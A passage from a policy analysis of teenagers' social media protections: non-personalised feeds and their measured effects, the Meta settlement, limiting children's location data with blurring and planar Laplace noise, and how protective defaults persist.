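The companies also told the court that SB 976 would make it harder to show minors age-appropriate content. Judge Davila doubted this. He added that the companies' rules treat posts encouraging self-harm as bad, but their recommenders may promote such posts anyway.

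The Facebook experiment gives some support to both sides. The table shows what happened to three types of content when feeds showed the newest posts first. The last column is an estimate that assumes people saw 21% fewer posts, in line with the fall in time spent.

| Content on Facebook | Usual share of the feed | Change in share | New share | Estimated change in amount seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
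| Untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% | +34% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% | −55% |
| Political posts | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% | −9% |

Users saw more posts from untrustworthy sources but far fewer uncivil ones. The share of political posts went up, but users probably saw slightly fewer of them because they spent less time on the app. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose less, by 22.1%, and uncivil content did not fall.

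Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that untrustworthy content rose because the newest-first feed removed Meta's ranking, which pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Meta could still apply this penalty to a non-profiled feed, because it depends on the source and not on who is looking at the post. The settlement lets Meta limit posts in its Non-Personalized Feed to protect platform integrity, which arguably covers such a penalty.

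Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the 2020 election* argues more broadly that a newest-first feed isn't a reasonable alternative to a ranked one. A ranked feed can draw on a huge pool of posts, including all those from every group and page a user has joined, because the ranking hides most of them. Sorting the same pool by time exposes all of them and rewards the accounts that post most. This is a fair objection to the version Meta tested, though a service could shrink the pool without using a profile.

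On X, 599 to 784 participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied about 27% of posts in the newest-first feed and 11% in the ranked feed, while political activists supplied 22% in the newest-first feed and 27% in the ranked feed. Posts in the ranked feed also tended to be more conservative. An experiment on the same platform, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users how they felt after each post. Users thought worse of their political opponents after reading posts picked by the engagement-based system than after reading posts from the newest-first feed.

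These results concern adults and politics, and regulators worry about mostly different harms to teenagers. We can infer little from the share of "uncivil" posts about runs of dieting or self-harm videos. How far a teenager's exposure to those runs falls will depend on which feed replaces the personalised one.

### Small creators and sellers

Meta describes showing small creators' new work to gradually larger audiences as one of its editorial choices. A rule that weakened this practice could make it harder for newcomers to find an audience. Davila acknowledged that YouTube had helped undiscovered singers and songwriters become famous.

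Alibaba's small sellers lost more than large ones when its home page did not use personal data. The number of different products on the page fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and 1,000 products from leading brands took up 90% of the space. Views of small and medium-sized sellers' products fell by 54% and their home page sales by 90%, compared with 27% and 79% for leading sellers.

This happened because Alibaba replaced the personalised page with a popularity list. On X, where the alternative was a newest-first feed of followed accounts, the pattern was the reverse, and switching off the ranked feed gave users more from smaller accounts. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the newest-first feed. Some of those likes came from the ranking itself, since a post that X promotes gets more chances to be liked, but the ranked feed still favoured posts that were already popular.

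A newest-first feed helps small creators only if they already have followers. Without profiling, a service could help new creators by reserving some places in its popular list, for instance one in ten, for a random selection of their videos that pass the safety filters. It could then show the videos that do well to a larger audience, much as Meta describes. However, many viewers would see videos that don't interest them.

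A rule for minors would also have a smaller effect than the Alibaba experiment did. Creators would lose personalised promotion only among teenagers with personalisation switched off, and could still reach adults as usual. Creators who make videos mainly for teenagers would be affected most.

### Users moving to rival services

When it announced its settlement, Meta (2026) said that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". It urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the same terms.

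The payment terms suggest that Meta's concern is more than rhetorical, though it has an obvious interest in its rivals facing the same limits. Meta would release about $5.3 billion of the settlement money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each makes a matching payment. Meta is calling on them to join, which would cost it more and reduce the time teenagers spend on its own apps.

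The claim is about time limits and night-time blocks, which lock teenagers out. A less personalised feed may push them away less strongly. The experimental results are mixed. Alibaba customers without personalised recommendations visited the site less, according to *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary of the study by the USC Marshall business school. On X, 78.9% of the users whom researchers moved off the ranked feed said they used the service at least as much as before, against 80.5% of those who stayed on that feed, and a gap that small could be chance. Participants were paid to stay in the study, which gave them a reason not to leave X, although the payment didn't require them to use it more often.

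Whether teenagers move to another service also depends on which companies have to follow the rule. If only one company changes its feed, a teenager can open another app and find a personalised one. California's SB 976 covers rival platforms too, so switching between them should not bring back a personalised feed, provided that both platforms know the user is a minor. Teenagers could still switch to games or streaming services that the law does not cover.

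To tell whether teenagers move to other apps when personalisation is switched off, a researcher needs their total time on the phone, broken down by app. If time on Instagram falls by 20 minutes and time on another video app rises by 20, the rule has moved the problem to another app. If time on Instagram falls by 20 minutes and total phone use falls by 15, most of that time has moved off the phone. A company's own figures show only the change in its own apps.

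### Advertising revenue and Acemoglu's argument

PPC Land's *Acemoglu says removing algorithmic feeds would break TikTok's business* (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, told Bloomberg in August 2026 that governments should go much further than default settings. He argued that platforms earn money from attention, so their feeds amplify "the most incendiary material", which gets views by making people angry. He wants social media without algorithmic feeds, as in the days of Myspace, an early social network. In his view, free speech protects what individuals say but not the algorithms that amplify it.

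Acemoglu expected that Facebook would still work under the rule, because people could read posts from their friends and from news sources they trust, but that TikTok would not, because its whole product depends on ranking videos for each viewer. He accepted that the rule would change the business's finances, but neither he nor the interviewers estimated by how much. He also did not say whether the rule would cover the auctions that decide which advertisement each user sees, which are also ranking systems.

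The interview builds on his earlier work. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, which he co-wrote, models a platform that can earn money from advertising or subscriptions. Some users know how much an advertisement is worth as information, and others overestimate it. Everyone in the model is worse off under advertising, because the naive users buy too much and the resulting demand harms the others as well. Walsh's *The case for taxing digital advertising* describes a proposal by Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson for a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. The tax would weaken the incentive to chase clicks but leave the choice of feed to the company, whereas the rule Acemoglu described in August would remove the feed directly.

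The experiments only partly support his argument about content. Without the ranked feed, abusive posts became less common on Facebook, and X showed fewer posts from activists and more from news organisations. But unreliable sources became more common on Facebook, so going back to the old feed doesn't guarantee "trusted news sources". His view of TikTok is also too strong as a claim about what is possible, because TikTok has offered a popularity-based feed in the EU since 2023. It is more plausible as a prediction about TikTok's profits if that were its only feed.

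To estimate the loss from a rule for minors, it helps to split advertising revenue into parts:

revenue = users × time per user × advertisements per hour × price per advertisement

A non-profiled feed reduces the first two. Profiling for advertising mainly affects the price, and platforms in the EU have already lost that part for known minors, whether or not they profile them for the feed.

Suppose teenagers bring in 5% of a company's advertising revenue (an invented figure) and all of them move to a newest-first feed. If their time falls by 21%, as in the Facebook experiment, and the number and price of advertisements per hour stay the same, the company loses about 1% of its total revenue, or roughly $600 million a quarter for Meta. The percentage would be higher for a service that has more young users or depends more on recommending strangers' videos. TikTok probably fits both descriptions.

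Meta appears to have expected little short-term effect from the settlement. In its announcement, it told investors to expect a legal charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and otherwise left its financial guidance unchanged. Most of the new measures had not started by then, so the guidance is weak evidence about later years. It is no evidence about rules that turn the personalised feed off by default, because the settlement does not do that.

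### What short trials on adults can show about teenagers

The average participant in the X experiment was about 50, and neither of the other two experiments set out to measure effects on minors. Teenagers may respond differently. They follow fewer news sources and their interests change faster, so an old profile may be less useful to them. They may also have more reason to leave an app whose feed bores them if their friends use another.

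Companies run randomised tests that include minors. TikTok withheld safeguards against repetitive content from a control group that included a 16-year-old. Companies usually keep the results of such tests to themselves, but a regulator with the power to demand information could ask for them.

**Users who arrive with a profile.** Most people in the experiments had already used a ranked feed for years. On X, participants who switched to a ranked feed began to follow more conservative political activists, and posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in their newest-first feed. Switching the ranked feed off did not undo this kind of change, because people kept following the accounts they had picked up. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier experiments that only switched ranking off found no political effects. Users who had chosen the newest-first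 feed may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

The effect of a default setting therefore depends on when it applies. A 13-year-old who opens a first account with profiling off builds a follow list without the recommender's help. A 16-year-old who turns profiling off after three years keeps a list the recommender helped to build, so the feed may change much less. Experiments that switch off personalisation for existing users are good evidence about the 16-year-old but may understate the effect on the 13-year-old.

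Cunningham (2023) explains why the Facebook experiments could detect only part of any effect on political attitudes. The newest-first feed ran for three months, but the researchers measured attitudes after about six weeks on average. Each participant's friends and family kept their usual feeds, and Facebook had already cut back partisan content. The researchers found changes of less than 0.03 standard deviations in hostility between supporters of the two parties, compared with a rise of about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham roughly estimates that the full effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would detect. He still doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation, partly because polarisation was growing before social media existed.

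A trial may not show the full effect of switching personalisation off by default for minors. During a trial, creators keep making videos for the personalised feed because nearly all their viewers still have it. If a law switched it off for millions of teenagers, creators who depend on those viewers might make fewer clips designed to hold attention for a few seconds. A short trial would also miss how people adapt. They might follow more accounts and come to like the new feed, or they might gradually leave, so the effect on time spent would shrink or grow after the researchers stopped measuring.

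The Meta settlement sets up an independent research foundation, and Meta will share data with it from users who consent. The foundation could run a trial by asking Meta to send one of its required reminders about the non-personalised feed to a random half of consenting teenagers now and to the rest three months later. Every teenager could still choose the feed at any time, so nobody would lose a protection.

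Suppose 15% of the teenagers who get the early reminder use the non-personalised feed, compared with 5% of the others, and the early group spends an average of 1.5 minutes a day less on the app. The reminder changed the feed for only 10% of the group, so those teenagers account for the whole difference:

1.5 minutes ÷ 0.10 = 15 minutes a day for each teenager who switched

The same calculation works for sleep, for answers to "was that time worth it?" and for total phone use. Measuring total phone use would also test Meta's claim about rival apps. The calculation assumes that the reminder affects teenagers only by getting them to change feeds. If the reminder also made some of them think about how long they scroll, the estimate would be too high. The result would apply to teenagers whom a reminder can persuade, who may have wanted to cut down already. A default would reach those who never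 respond to a reminder, and introducing it region by region in random order would be a better test for them.

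## Limiting the use of location

A teenager who turns off profiling may still be sharing their location, because apps usually control location with a separate setting. Location also carries a risk that viewing history does not, since another person can use it to find the child. A service has to limit both how its recommender uses location and what other users can see of it.

### How a service learns where someone is

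| Source | How it reveals location | Usual precision | Does refusing the phone's location permission stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The phone times signals from satellites such as GPS | A few metres outdoors | Yes |
| Wi-Fi | The phone lists nearby routers, and a database gives their positions | Tens of metres | Mostly |
| Bluetooth | The phone detects a beacon at a known place, such as a shop | A few metres | Mostly, though Bluetooth often has its own permission |
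| IP address | A database matches the address to an area | Town or region, sometimes wrong | No |
| Photo data | The camera writes coordinates into the image file | A few metres | No, if the camera app had permission |
| Tagged posts | The user or a friend names the place | Anything from a café to a country | No |
| Inference from behaviour | Software guesses from followed accounts, searches or friends' locations | Anything from a school to a region | No |

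Suppose a 15-year-old in London refuses a video app permission to use location, then uploads a film of a skate ramp in the back garden. If the phone's camera recorded coordinates in the file, they reveal where the family lives. The app should delete the coordinates on the phone before the upload. If it deletes them only when it publishes the film, viewers can't see them but the company has already received them.

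The ICO's *10. Geolocation*, a chapter of the Children's Code, defines geolocation data as data taken from a user's device that indicates where the device is, including GPS data and data about connections to local Wi-Fi equipment. IP addresses are harder to classify because their main purpose is to deliver data, and they reveal location as a by-product. The ICO nevertheless included the collection of IP addresses in its review of how social media and video platforms handle children's location.

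A guess at a child's location based on the accounts they follow doesn't come from the device, so it may fall outside this definition. It is still profiling, so the Code's separate rule on profiling should keep it off by default. That leaves a gap when a child turns recommendations on but leaves location off. A recommender that groups users who watch the same videos could put pupils from one school together without storing the school's name. The company can test for this by trying to predict users' towns from the lists of numbers its model has learned about them. If the predictions are accurate, the model contains information about location.

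A separate UK law on electronic communications, known as PECR, has its own rules for location data. They mainly concern data that a phone network produces, such as which base stations a handset has used, and generally don't cover GPS readings from a smartphone. An app that falls outside PECR must still follow the Code.

### What recommenders do with location

A recommender can use location to find local videos, predict what a user will like, or sort items by distance. Even a feed that doesn't profile users may use location, as TikTok's does in the EU when it shows what is popular in the user's area. Showing locally popular videos requires only the user's region, which the app can work out at each visit and then discard.

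Suggesting people is riskier than suggesting content. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says Snapchat's Find Friends feature builds its list from information such as age, location, phone contacts and existing friends. The feature is meant to help users find people they know, but it can also show users to strangers.

A map app needs location to give directions, but the ICO treats suggestions of places to visit as an extra that needs its own setting, off by default. Companies have a commercial reason to offer these suggestions. According to *Snap reports on Snap Map data for brands* (Hutchinson, 2026), Snap, which owns Snapchat, said its map can help brands increase engagement, though it noted that most users still turn to Google Maps for location information.

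Services can restrict ad targeting and still use location. Before the Children's Code took full effect, Facebook and Instagram limited ad targeting for under-18s to age and location, according to the ICO's *Protecting children's privacy online*. Advertisers could no longer target teenagers by their activity, but could still target them by area.

### Being found and being profiled

Other users can use a child's location to go to where the child is. The ICO's *Geolocation tracking* lists stalking, bullying and harassment among the dangers when location sharing is on by default, is not obvious to the child or stays on after use. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the ICO has also cited research in which children received unwanted messages after posting images tagged with their location.

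A company can use location data to build a record of where a child lives, studies and spends weekends, even if no other user sees it. A control that stops other users from seeing a child's location may not stop the company from building this record, and vice versa.

| Control | Being found by other users | Being profiled by the service |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the child from the map | Prevents it on the map; tagged posts remain | No effect |
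| Refuse the phone's location permission | Stops live tracking; tagged posts remain | Leaves IP address, tags and inference |
| Service blurs the location before showing it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Phone blurs the location before sending it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Bar location from ranking and advertising | Stops location-based suggestions to strangers; the map still works | Prevents these uses, but the record may remain |
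| Delete each position after use | Little effect while sharing is on | Prevents a history of movements |

Hiding the child from a map isn't enough if the app still shows distances. Suppose an app displays how far away each nearby user is, and a stranger fakes their own position to take readings from three points. On a grid measured in kilometres, the stranger stands at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the app shows the teenager 2.5, 3.2 and 2.5 km away. Subtracting the squares of the distances gives the teenager's position:

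x = (2.5² − 3.2² + 4²) / 8 ≈ 1.5

y = (2.5² − 2.5² + 4²) / 8 = 2

If a service shows exact distances, a stranger can find a teenager's exact location by checking the distance from several fake positions. Showing a band such as "within 5 km" helps less than it seems to, because the stranger can move their fake position until the label changes and so find the edge of the band. The service should therefore calculate the band from a location it has already blurred.

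### Turning visibility off again, and showing that tracking is on

The Children's Code requires location sharing with other users to turn off after each session, because children may forget to turn it off themselves. Without this rule, a 14-year-old who shares their location to meet friends at a concert may not remember on Monday that a dozen people can still see it.

A strict reading would make a friend map nearly useless, since a session may last only a few minutes and most of the map would be empty. A timer fits the purpose better. The teenager picks two friends and an end time, and sharing stops then even if the app is closed. If sharing has to outlast the session, for example during a walk home, the service would need the compelling-reason exception, and a short period chosen by the child is much easier to justify than an indefinite one.

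Resetting location sharing to off protects the child only from other users. A company could still record the child's position after switching off the map display, so the service should also stop requesting the phone's location when sharing ends.

The ICO also expects a service to tell children about its use of location when they sign up and each time they open the service, and to prompt them to talk to a trusted adult if they don't understand. The sign that tracking is on should also make clear when it is off. Children should see the same sign when a parent is tracking them, and the ICO's *Recommended actions in the Children’s code* suggests a lit-up icon or a pop-up for this.

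Phones already display a small symbol when an app uses location, but the symbol doesn't show who can see that location. A message such as "Two friends can see your street until 6 pm" would tell a child much more. The service should show its sign only when it tracks or shares location. If the sign also appeared for every IP address, it would always be on, and children would learn to ignore it.

### Choosing how much precision to keep

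The ICO asks services to decide how precise a location each part of the service needs, and its audit guidance, *Geolocation data*, suggests different settings for different levels of service. A friend map, a list of local events and a choice of language need different levels of precision.

A service can avoid requesting or displaying location altogether. X no longer lets under-18s opt in to sharing their location, according to the ICO's *Improving online privacy for up to 11.7 million children* (2026). This goes further than the Code, which lets children turn sharing on. It makes sense on a service where most posts are public, but on a family app it would remove the main benefit.

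An app can limit location data by keeping only a user's city or country. The ICO reported in March 2025 that BeReal, a photo-sharing app, had dropped street-level location for under-18s and kept the city. Friends can still see that someone is on holiday in Rome, but not which hotel they are in. The protection depends on the size of the place, because naming a village of 200 people reveals far more than naming London.

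The phone can round its coordinates. At London's latitude, rounding to two decimal places of a degree gives the same reported position for everyone within a rectangle of about 1.1 km by 0.7 km. Repeated reports from home reveal nothing new because they are all the same. But if a teenager's reported position changes just as a bus crosses the edge of a rectangle, an observer learns almost exactly where they were at that moment. A rural rectangle may also contain only one house.

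A phone can add noise to its location by reporting a random point near the true one. *Geo-indistinguishability* (Miguel Andrés and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee. Any given report is at most e^(εd) times as likely from one true location as from another at a distance d, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose ε is ln 4 per 200 metres, or about 0.0069 per metre. Then any report is at most four times as likely from one address as from another 200 metres away. If an observer initially thought a teenager was equally likely to live at either address, the report could raise the probability of one to at most 80%. For addresses 400 metres apart, the ratio can be up to 16 and the probability could reach 94%, so the noise hides the teenager's street much better than their district.

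With on-device processing, the service sends the phone all the listings for a region, and the phone sorts them by distance without reporting its location. The company learns only the region at this point, but a later request for the video about one particular café suggests that the user is near it. Downloading several videos at a time, chosen partly at random, would hide the user's location better but use more data.

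### The planar Laplace method

Andrés and colleagues meet their guarantee with the planar Laplace distribution, a two-dimensional version of a standard bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The probability density of reporting a point at distance r from the true location is:

(ε² / 2π) × e^(−εr)

A circle of radius r has a circumference of 2πr, so more points lie at a large distance from the true location than at a small one. Multiplying the probability density at a point by this circumference gives the density of the distance between the reported location and the true one, ε²re^(−εr), whose mean is 2/ε. With ε at ln 4 per 200 metres, the mean distance is 400 / ln 4, or about 289 metres. Half of all reports land within about 242 metres of the true location, and 95% within about 684 metres.

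To produce a report, the phone:

1. picks a direction at random;
2. picks two random numbers u and v between 0 and 1;
3. moves the point by −(ln u + ln v) / ε metres in that direction.

If u is 0.5 and v is 0.3, the point moves about 274 metres. It may land somewhere the teenager clearly isn't, such as a river. The phone can then move it to the nearest street without weakening the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the true location again.

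When the teenager wants something nearby, the phone has to request more results than it needs. To find every skate park within 300 metres with 95% confidence, it has to request all those within about 984 metres of the reported point and discard the ones that are too far away. That is roughly eleven times the area. The extra data is trivial for a list of skate parks but could be substantial for videos.

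### Why repeated reports weaken the protection

Each location report adds noise in a new direction, so the errors tend to cancel when someone averages the reports. If a teenager's phone sends a new noisy position from home every evening, an observer can average those positions to estimate where the home is.

| Reports from the same place | Average distance from the centre of the reports to the true place | Displacement each report would need to keep the original guarantee |
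|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 m | 289 m |
| 10 | 98 m | 2.9 km |
| 30 | 57 m | 8.7 km |
| 100 | 31 m | 29 km |

The guarantee weakens in the same way. With ten independent reports, the factor of four for two addresses 200 metres apart becomes 4¹⁰, or about a million. To keep the factor at four over ten reports, the phone has to divide ε by ten, which multiplies the average displacement by ten. Keeping it at four over a month of nightly reports would put each report off by almost 9 km on average, which is too far for meeting a friend and little more precise than naming the town.

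The phone can avoid this by drawing the noise once for each place and reusing the same blurred point whenever the teenager returns, so averaging reveals nothing more. However, the observer can still see that the teenager has come back to the same place, and a point that appears every night is probably near home. The phone also has to store and protect a list of the places it has blurred.

Adding noise to a location therefore works better for a single question, such as "what is on near here?", than for a friend map that updates all day. For such a map, a city-level label is easier than noise for a teenager to understand and for an auditor to check.

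### Snap Map and Instagram Map

Snap Map shows users where their friends are. Snap told Ofcom that sharing is off by default and possible only between friends. Parent Zone's *Everything parents need to know about Snapchat* warns that the locations are fairly accurate and sometimes reveal a street name. Users who have enabled the map can choose Ghost Mode, which hides them from everyone.

Meta launched Instagram's map in the United States in August 2025. People can share their last active location with friends they choose, and the map also shows posts tagged with a location. The two features need separate controls, since a teenager who never shares their position may still tag a post with their school's location.

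By December 2025 the ICO was discussing with both companies whether their maps complied with the law. Snap promised that by the end of that month it would finish a comprehensive review of how it handles location, and the ICO said it would then decide whether to act further. On 19 August 2026 the ICO announced it had secured improvements to location sharing on Snapchat and Instagram and a commitment from Snapchat to tighten its age checks, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026).

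The ICO's engagement with Snapchat led to changes after at least eight months, without a fine or a court case. Snapchat already had location sharing off by default, so that alone had not settled whether it complied with the Code. The ICO's concerns were more likely about the Code's other requirements, on location precision and on switching sharing back off, though they may have been wider.

Sharing location only with friends can still expose a child to strangers. The app's Find Friends feature may suggest a stranger, who can then send a friend request. If the child accepts it and shares their location, the stranger can see the child's street.

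On 6 November 2026, Ofcom announced that Snapchat had begun turning Find Friends off by default for children in the UK (Reuters, *Snapchat starts disabling friend-finder feature for UK children, regulator says*, 2026). Snap had committed to the change in May. Oliver Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety group, called it "long overdue" and said that Ofcom would monitor the rollout.

In 2025, the children's charity NSPCC analysed police data and found that 40% of recorded offences of sexual communication with a child took place on Snapchat, where police had identified the platform. The figure doesn't show how many of these offences began with Find Friends or involved location, and Snapchat's popularity with children accounts for some of it. The figure is still a good reason to treat friend suggestions and maps as one system.

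The new default helps only if Snapchat knows who is a child. Ofcom said in May that 32% of UK children aged 8 to 12 used the app, although its minimum age is 13. Snap has told Ofcom that it expects to have effective checks for under-18s running before 2027.

The UK's planned social media ban for under-16s may soon remove most of the maps' younger users. The *Fact sheet* (2026) from the UK culture department (DCMS) says the ban will follow Australia's model, which covered Snapchat and Instagram. The two maps would then matter mainly for 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom contact with strangers will be off by default.

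### Objection: location keeps children safe

Snap presents some uses of its map as safety features, including Home Safe and the expanded arrival notifications described in its *Latest Safety and Impact News*. The ICO partly agrees, recognising that location sharing can help parents give children more independence while keeping them safe, and help children stay in touch with friends and family.

A phone can notify a parent that a child has arrived home without creating a permanent record of the child's movements. It can check its location on the device, send one message when it reaches home, and then stop checking. Neither the parent nor the company needs the route.

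If location sharing is off by default, a child in trouble may not have turned it on, and by then it may be too late. This is a serious argument for having it on by default in a family safeguarding app, where location may be part of the core service. The argument is weaker for a social app with hundreds of "friends", because sharing a child's location with all of them also helps the people the child might need protecting from. A service could prompt a child to choose one or two trusted contacts for emergencies, and keep that setting separate from the social map and the recommender.

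Parents can misuse tracking too. A 16-year-old with a controlling parent may be less safe when the parent can see every visit to a friend or a clinic, so the sign that monitoring is on also protects the child from such misuse.

### Objection: local services need it

Recommendations for local news, events and shops are useful, and teenagers without a car may care more than adults about what is close by. Town-level location is enough for most of these recommendations, and a user can type the name of a town. Precise location helps when someone wants the nearest bus stop, and the app can ask for it once at that moment.

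If a service stores the town a user gives, its feed can fall under California's SB 976, so the service should treat the town as a search term and discard it after the visit. Companies may also want location data to measure demand in different areas, which the ICO lists as a possible compelling reason for using it. A sensible limit would be to count visits by region without recording who made them.

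### Objection: the service must know which law applies

A company that applies different defaults in London and San José needs to know each user's country and, in the United States, their state, but not their street. The service can normally infer the country and state from the IP address even when location is turned off, so it should treat each use of the IP address as a separate purpose. The table shows a possible way to separate these purposes for a child's account.

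| Use of the IP address | With location off | What the service keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Send data to the phone | On | Nothing after the visit |
| Work out which law applies | On | Country or US state |
| Detect fake views and stolen accounts | On | The address, for a short fixed period |
| Choose a national list of popular videos | On | Nothing; the app looks up the country again at each visit |
| Suggest nearby people or places | Off | Nothing |
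| Target advertisements by town | Off | Nothing |

The recommender should not have access to the record of which law applies. Otherwise, information the company collected to protect the child becomes another input to the feed.

IP lookups are sometimes wrong, particularly near borders and on mobile networks. If an app can't determine whether a 15-year-old is in California or just across the state line in Nevada, it could start with the non-profiled feed and ask which state the teenager lives in. If the answer is wrong or missing, the teenager loses at most a personalised feed.

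Teenagers can also use a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another place, to appear to be somewhere with weaker rules. Requiring satellite positioning would catch some of them, but the company would have to collect every user's precise location. Comparing the IP address with the country set in the phone's app store is less intrusive. It would catch a user in London who appears to be in Texas, but not one in California who appears to be in Nevada.

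## Designing settings that stay protective

Turning profiling and location off at sign-up protects teenagers only while the settings stay off. Suppose 5% of users ever change a setting. With the same menu and switch, the service would profile 50 of every 1,000 teenagers if profiling starts off and 950 if it starts on.

The default matters less as more people change the setting. If 30% of 1,000 people change whichever default they are given, 700 end up with the protective setting when it is the default and 300 when it is not. At 50%, the default makes no difference.

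### How often people keep a default

Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse published an early experiment on privacy defaults in 2002. They asked people who had filled in an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about further surveys. When people had to tick a box to join the mailing list, 48% ended up on it, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to stay off. The wording of the question changed along with the default, so the default may not explain the whole gap.

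In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and three colleagues combined 58 experiments on defaults with about 74,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people who end up with an option from 50% to 75%. Results varied widely, and two experiments found the opposite effect. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. A child may well assume that a company recommends whatever is switched on, and a teenager who has had a personalised feed for three years may see turning it off as a loss.

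People can keep a default without wanting it. Before April 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps unless the user found the setting that limited it, and most users never did. Apple then made apps ask first. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry found that about 4% of daily users in the United States allowed tracking. Later counts were higher, partly because some firms left out people who never saw the question. Even so, many people who had left tracking on refused it once an app asked.

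The main recent figure for teenagers comes from Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced in 2024 with protective settings already on. According to Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, 97% of US users aged 13 to 15 have stayed within the restrictions. But under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure combines teenagers who were content, teenagers who never looked at the settings and teenagers whose parents refused. Meta's page doesn't give a figure for 16- and 17-year-olds, which would be better evidence of the default's effect because they can loosen most of the settings themselves.

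### The trial evidence on "Take a Break"

The states' trial against Meta in August 2026 produced better evidence of what happens when a protection is optional. Instagram's Take a Break feature, launched in December 2021, suggests a pause after a set time in the app. At first, teenagers had to turn it on themselves. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teens used it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

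When the feature launched, Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of the teenagers who turned it on in early tests had kept it on. This is compatible with low use. If 18 in 1,000 teenagers were using the feature and at least 90% of those who tried it had kept it, no more than 20 in 1,000 had ever turned it on. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the usage figure.

Meta made the feature the default for teenagers in September 2024. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, reports that a team at Instagram had asked for this earlier, at least for younger teenagers. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on the team, testified that the team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. According to The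 Jerusalem Post, Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, acknowledged that the company knew fewer people would use the feature if it wasn't the default.

Mosseri's explanation was that "most teens didn't want it". The 1.8% figure doesn't show whether he was right, because it doesn't separate teenagers who rejected the feature from those who had never heard of it. Instagram could have found out by showing a random group of teenagers a neutral question about the feature. The settlement ended the trial early, so the court never ruled on these claims.

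Turning Take a Break on by default reached far more teenagers but did not make the message more effective. Teenagers could swipe it away, and Mosseri said the notifications "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". By contrast, when profiling is off by default, the company stops processing the data without the teenager having to respond to anything.

### Who may change a setting, and what they learn first

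Under the Children's Code, a service should explain a setting in language suited to the child's age when the child tries to change it, and consider whether the risk calls for anything more, such as a further age check. The ICO suggests in its design guidance that younger children may need a parent to make the change, while older ones may need only clear and neutral information.

The information has to explain what will happen to the child's data. Suppose the 15-year-old in London taps the switch for recommended videos. A neutral screen might say:

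*We will record which videos you watch and use this to choose others. We will delete the record if you turn this off.*

A clear prompt explains what the app will record and, below that, shows two buttons of the same size, "Turn on" and "Keep off". A manipulative version might leave out the recording and say "Get the full experience", with a bright "Yes" button and a small grey "Maybe later", which gives the app an excuse to ask again the next day.

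The Code bars services from nudging children towards weaker privacy. A nudge is a design feature that steers people towards the choice the designer prefers. The ICO does allow nudges towards stronger privacy, especially for younger children.

The same principle can apply to how many purposes a switch covers. Under the Code, each optional use has its own switch, so a careful child could have a dozen to turn off again later. A single "turn everything off" button solves this without weakening the protection, whereas a "turn everything on" button would bundle purposes that the Code requires a service to keep separate.

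The Meta judgment uses a similar asymmetry for its daily time limit. Either the teenager or a supervising parent can set a stricter limit, but only the parent can approve a looser one.

### How long a choice lasts

When a child weakens a setting, the ICO generally expects the service to offer a choice between keeping the change permanently and returning to the high-privacy default at the end of the session. According to PPC Land, the Meta judgment requires Meta to first ask parents who relax the daily limit whether the change should last for today, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back. A parent who allows extra time for a school trip can therefore choose a temporary change and doesn't have to remember to restore the limit.

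Software updates can easily undo privacy settings. Under the Code, an update must keep the choices a child has already made. If it adds a new feature, or changes an existing one so much that the earlier choice no longer applies, the new setting must default to high privacy.

The table applies these rules to recommendations in the video app. The row on new phones is a design suggestion that works only if the company stores the choice with the account, not on the device.

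| Event | Child left recommendations off | Child turned them on for one session | Child turned them on permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to another part of the app | Off | On | On |
| Ends the session and returns later | Off | Off | On |
| Installs an update that leaves the feature unchanged | Off | Off | On |
| Installs an update that adds a new use of viewing history | Off | Off | On for the old use, off for the new one |
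| Logs in on a new phone | Off | Off | On |

The Code asks services to let each user of a shared tablet have a profile with separate settings where possible. Otherwise a nine-year-old who picks up the family tablet gets the settings a parent chose for their own use.

A service also has to decide what happens to a user's settings at 18. Bell (2026) notes in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out of the Instagram* that the opt-out in the Meta settlement is for teenagers only. If Instagram withdrew it on a user's eighteenth birthday, someone who had declined personalisation for years would go back to a personalised feed without asking to. Keeping the earlier choice until the user changes it would avoid this.

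### The Amsterdam order on Meta's feeds

A Dutch case tested how long a user's choice of feed has to last, for adults as well as teenagers. Meta already offered the feed without profiling that Article 38 of the DSA requires. But the option was not prominent, and the apps returned to the profiled feed after the user closed them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, joined other organisations in complaining to the Irish regulator in April 2025 and then sued Meta in Amsterdam.

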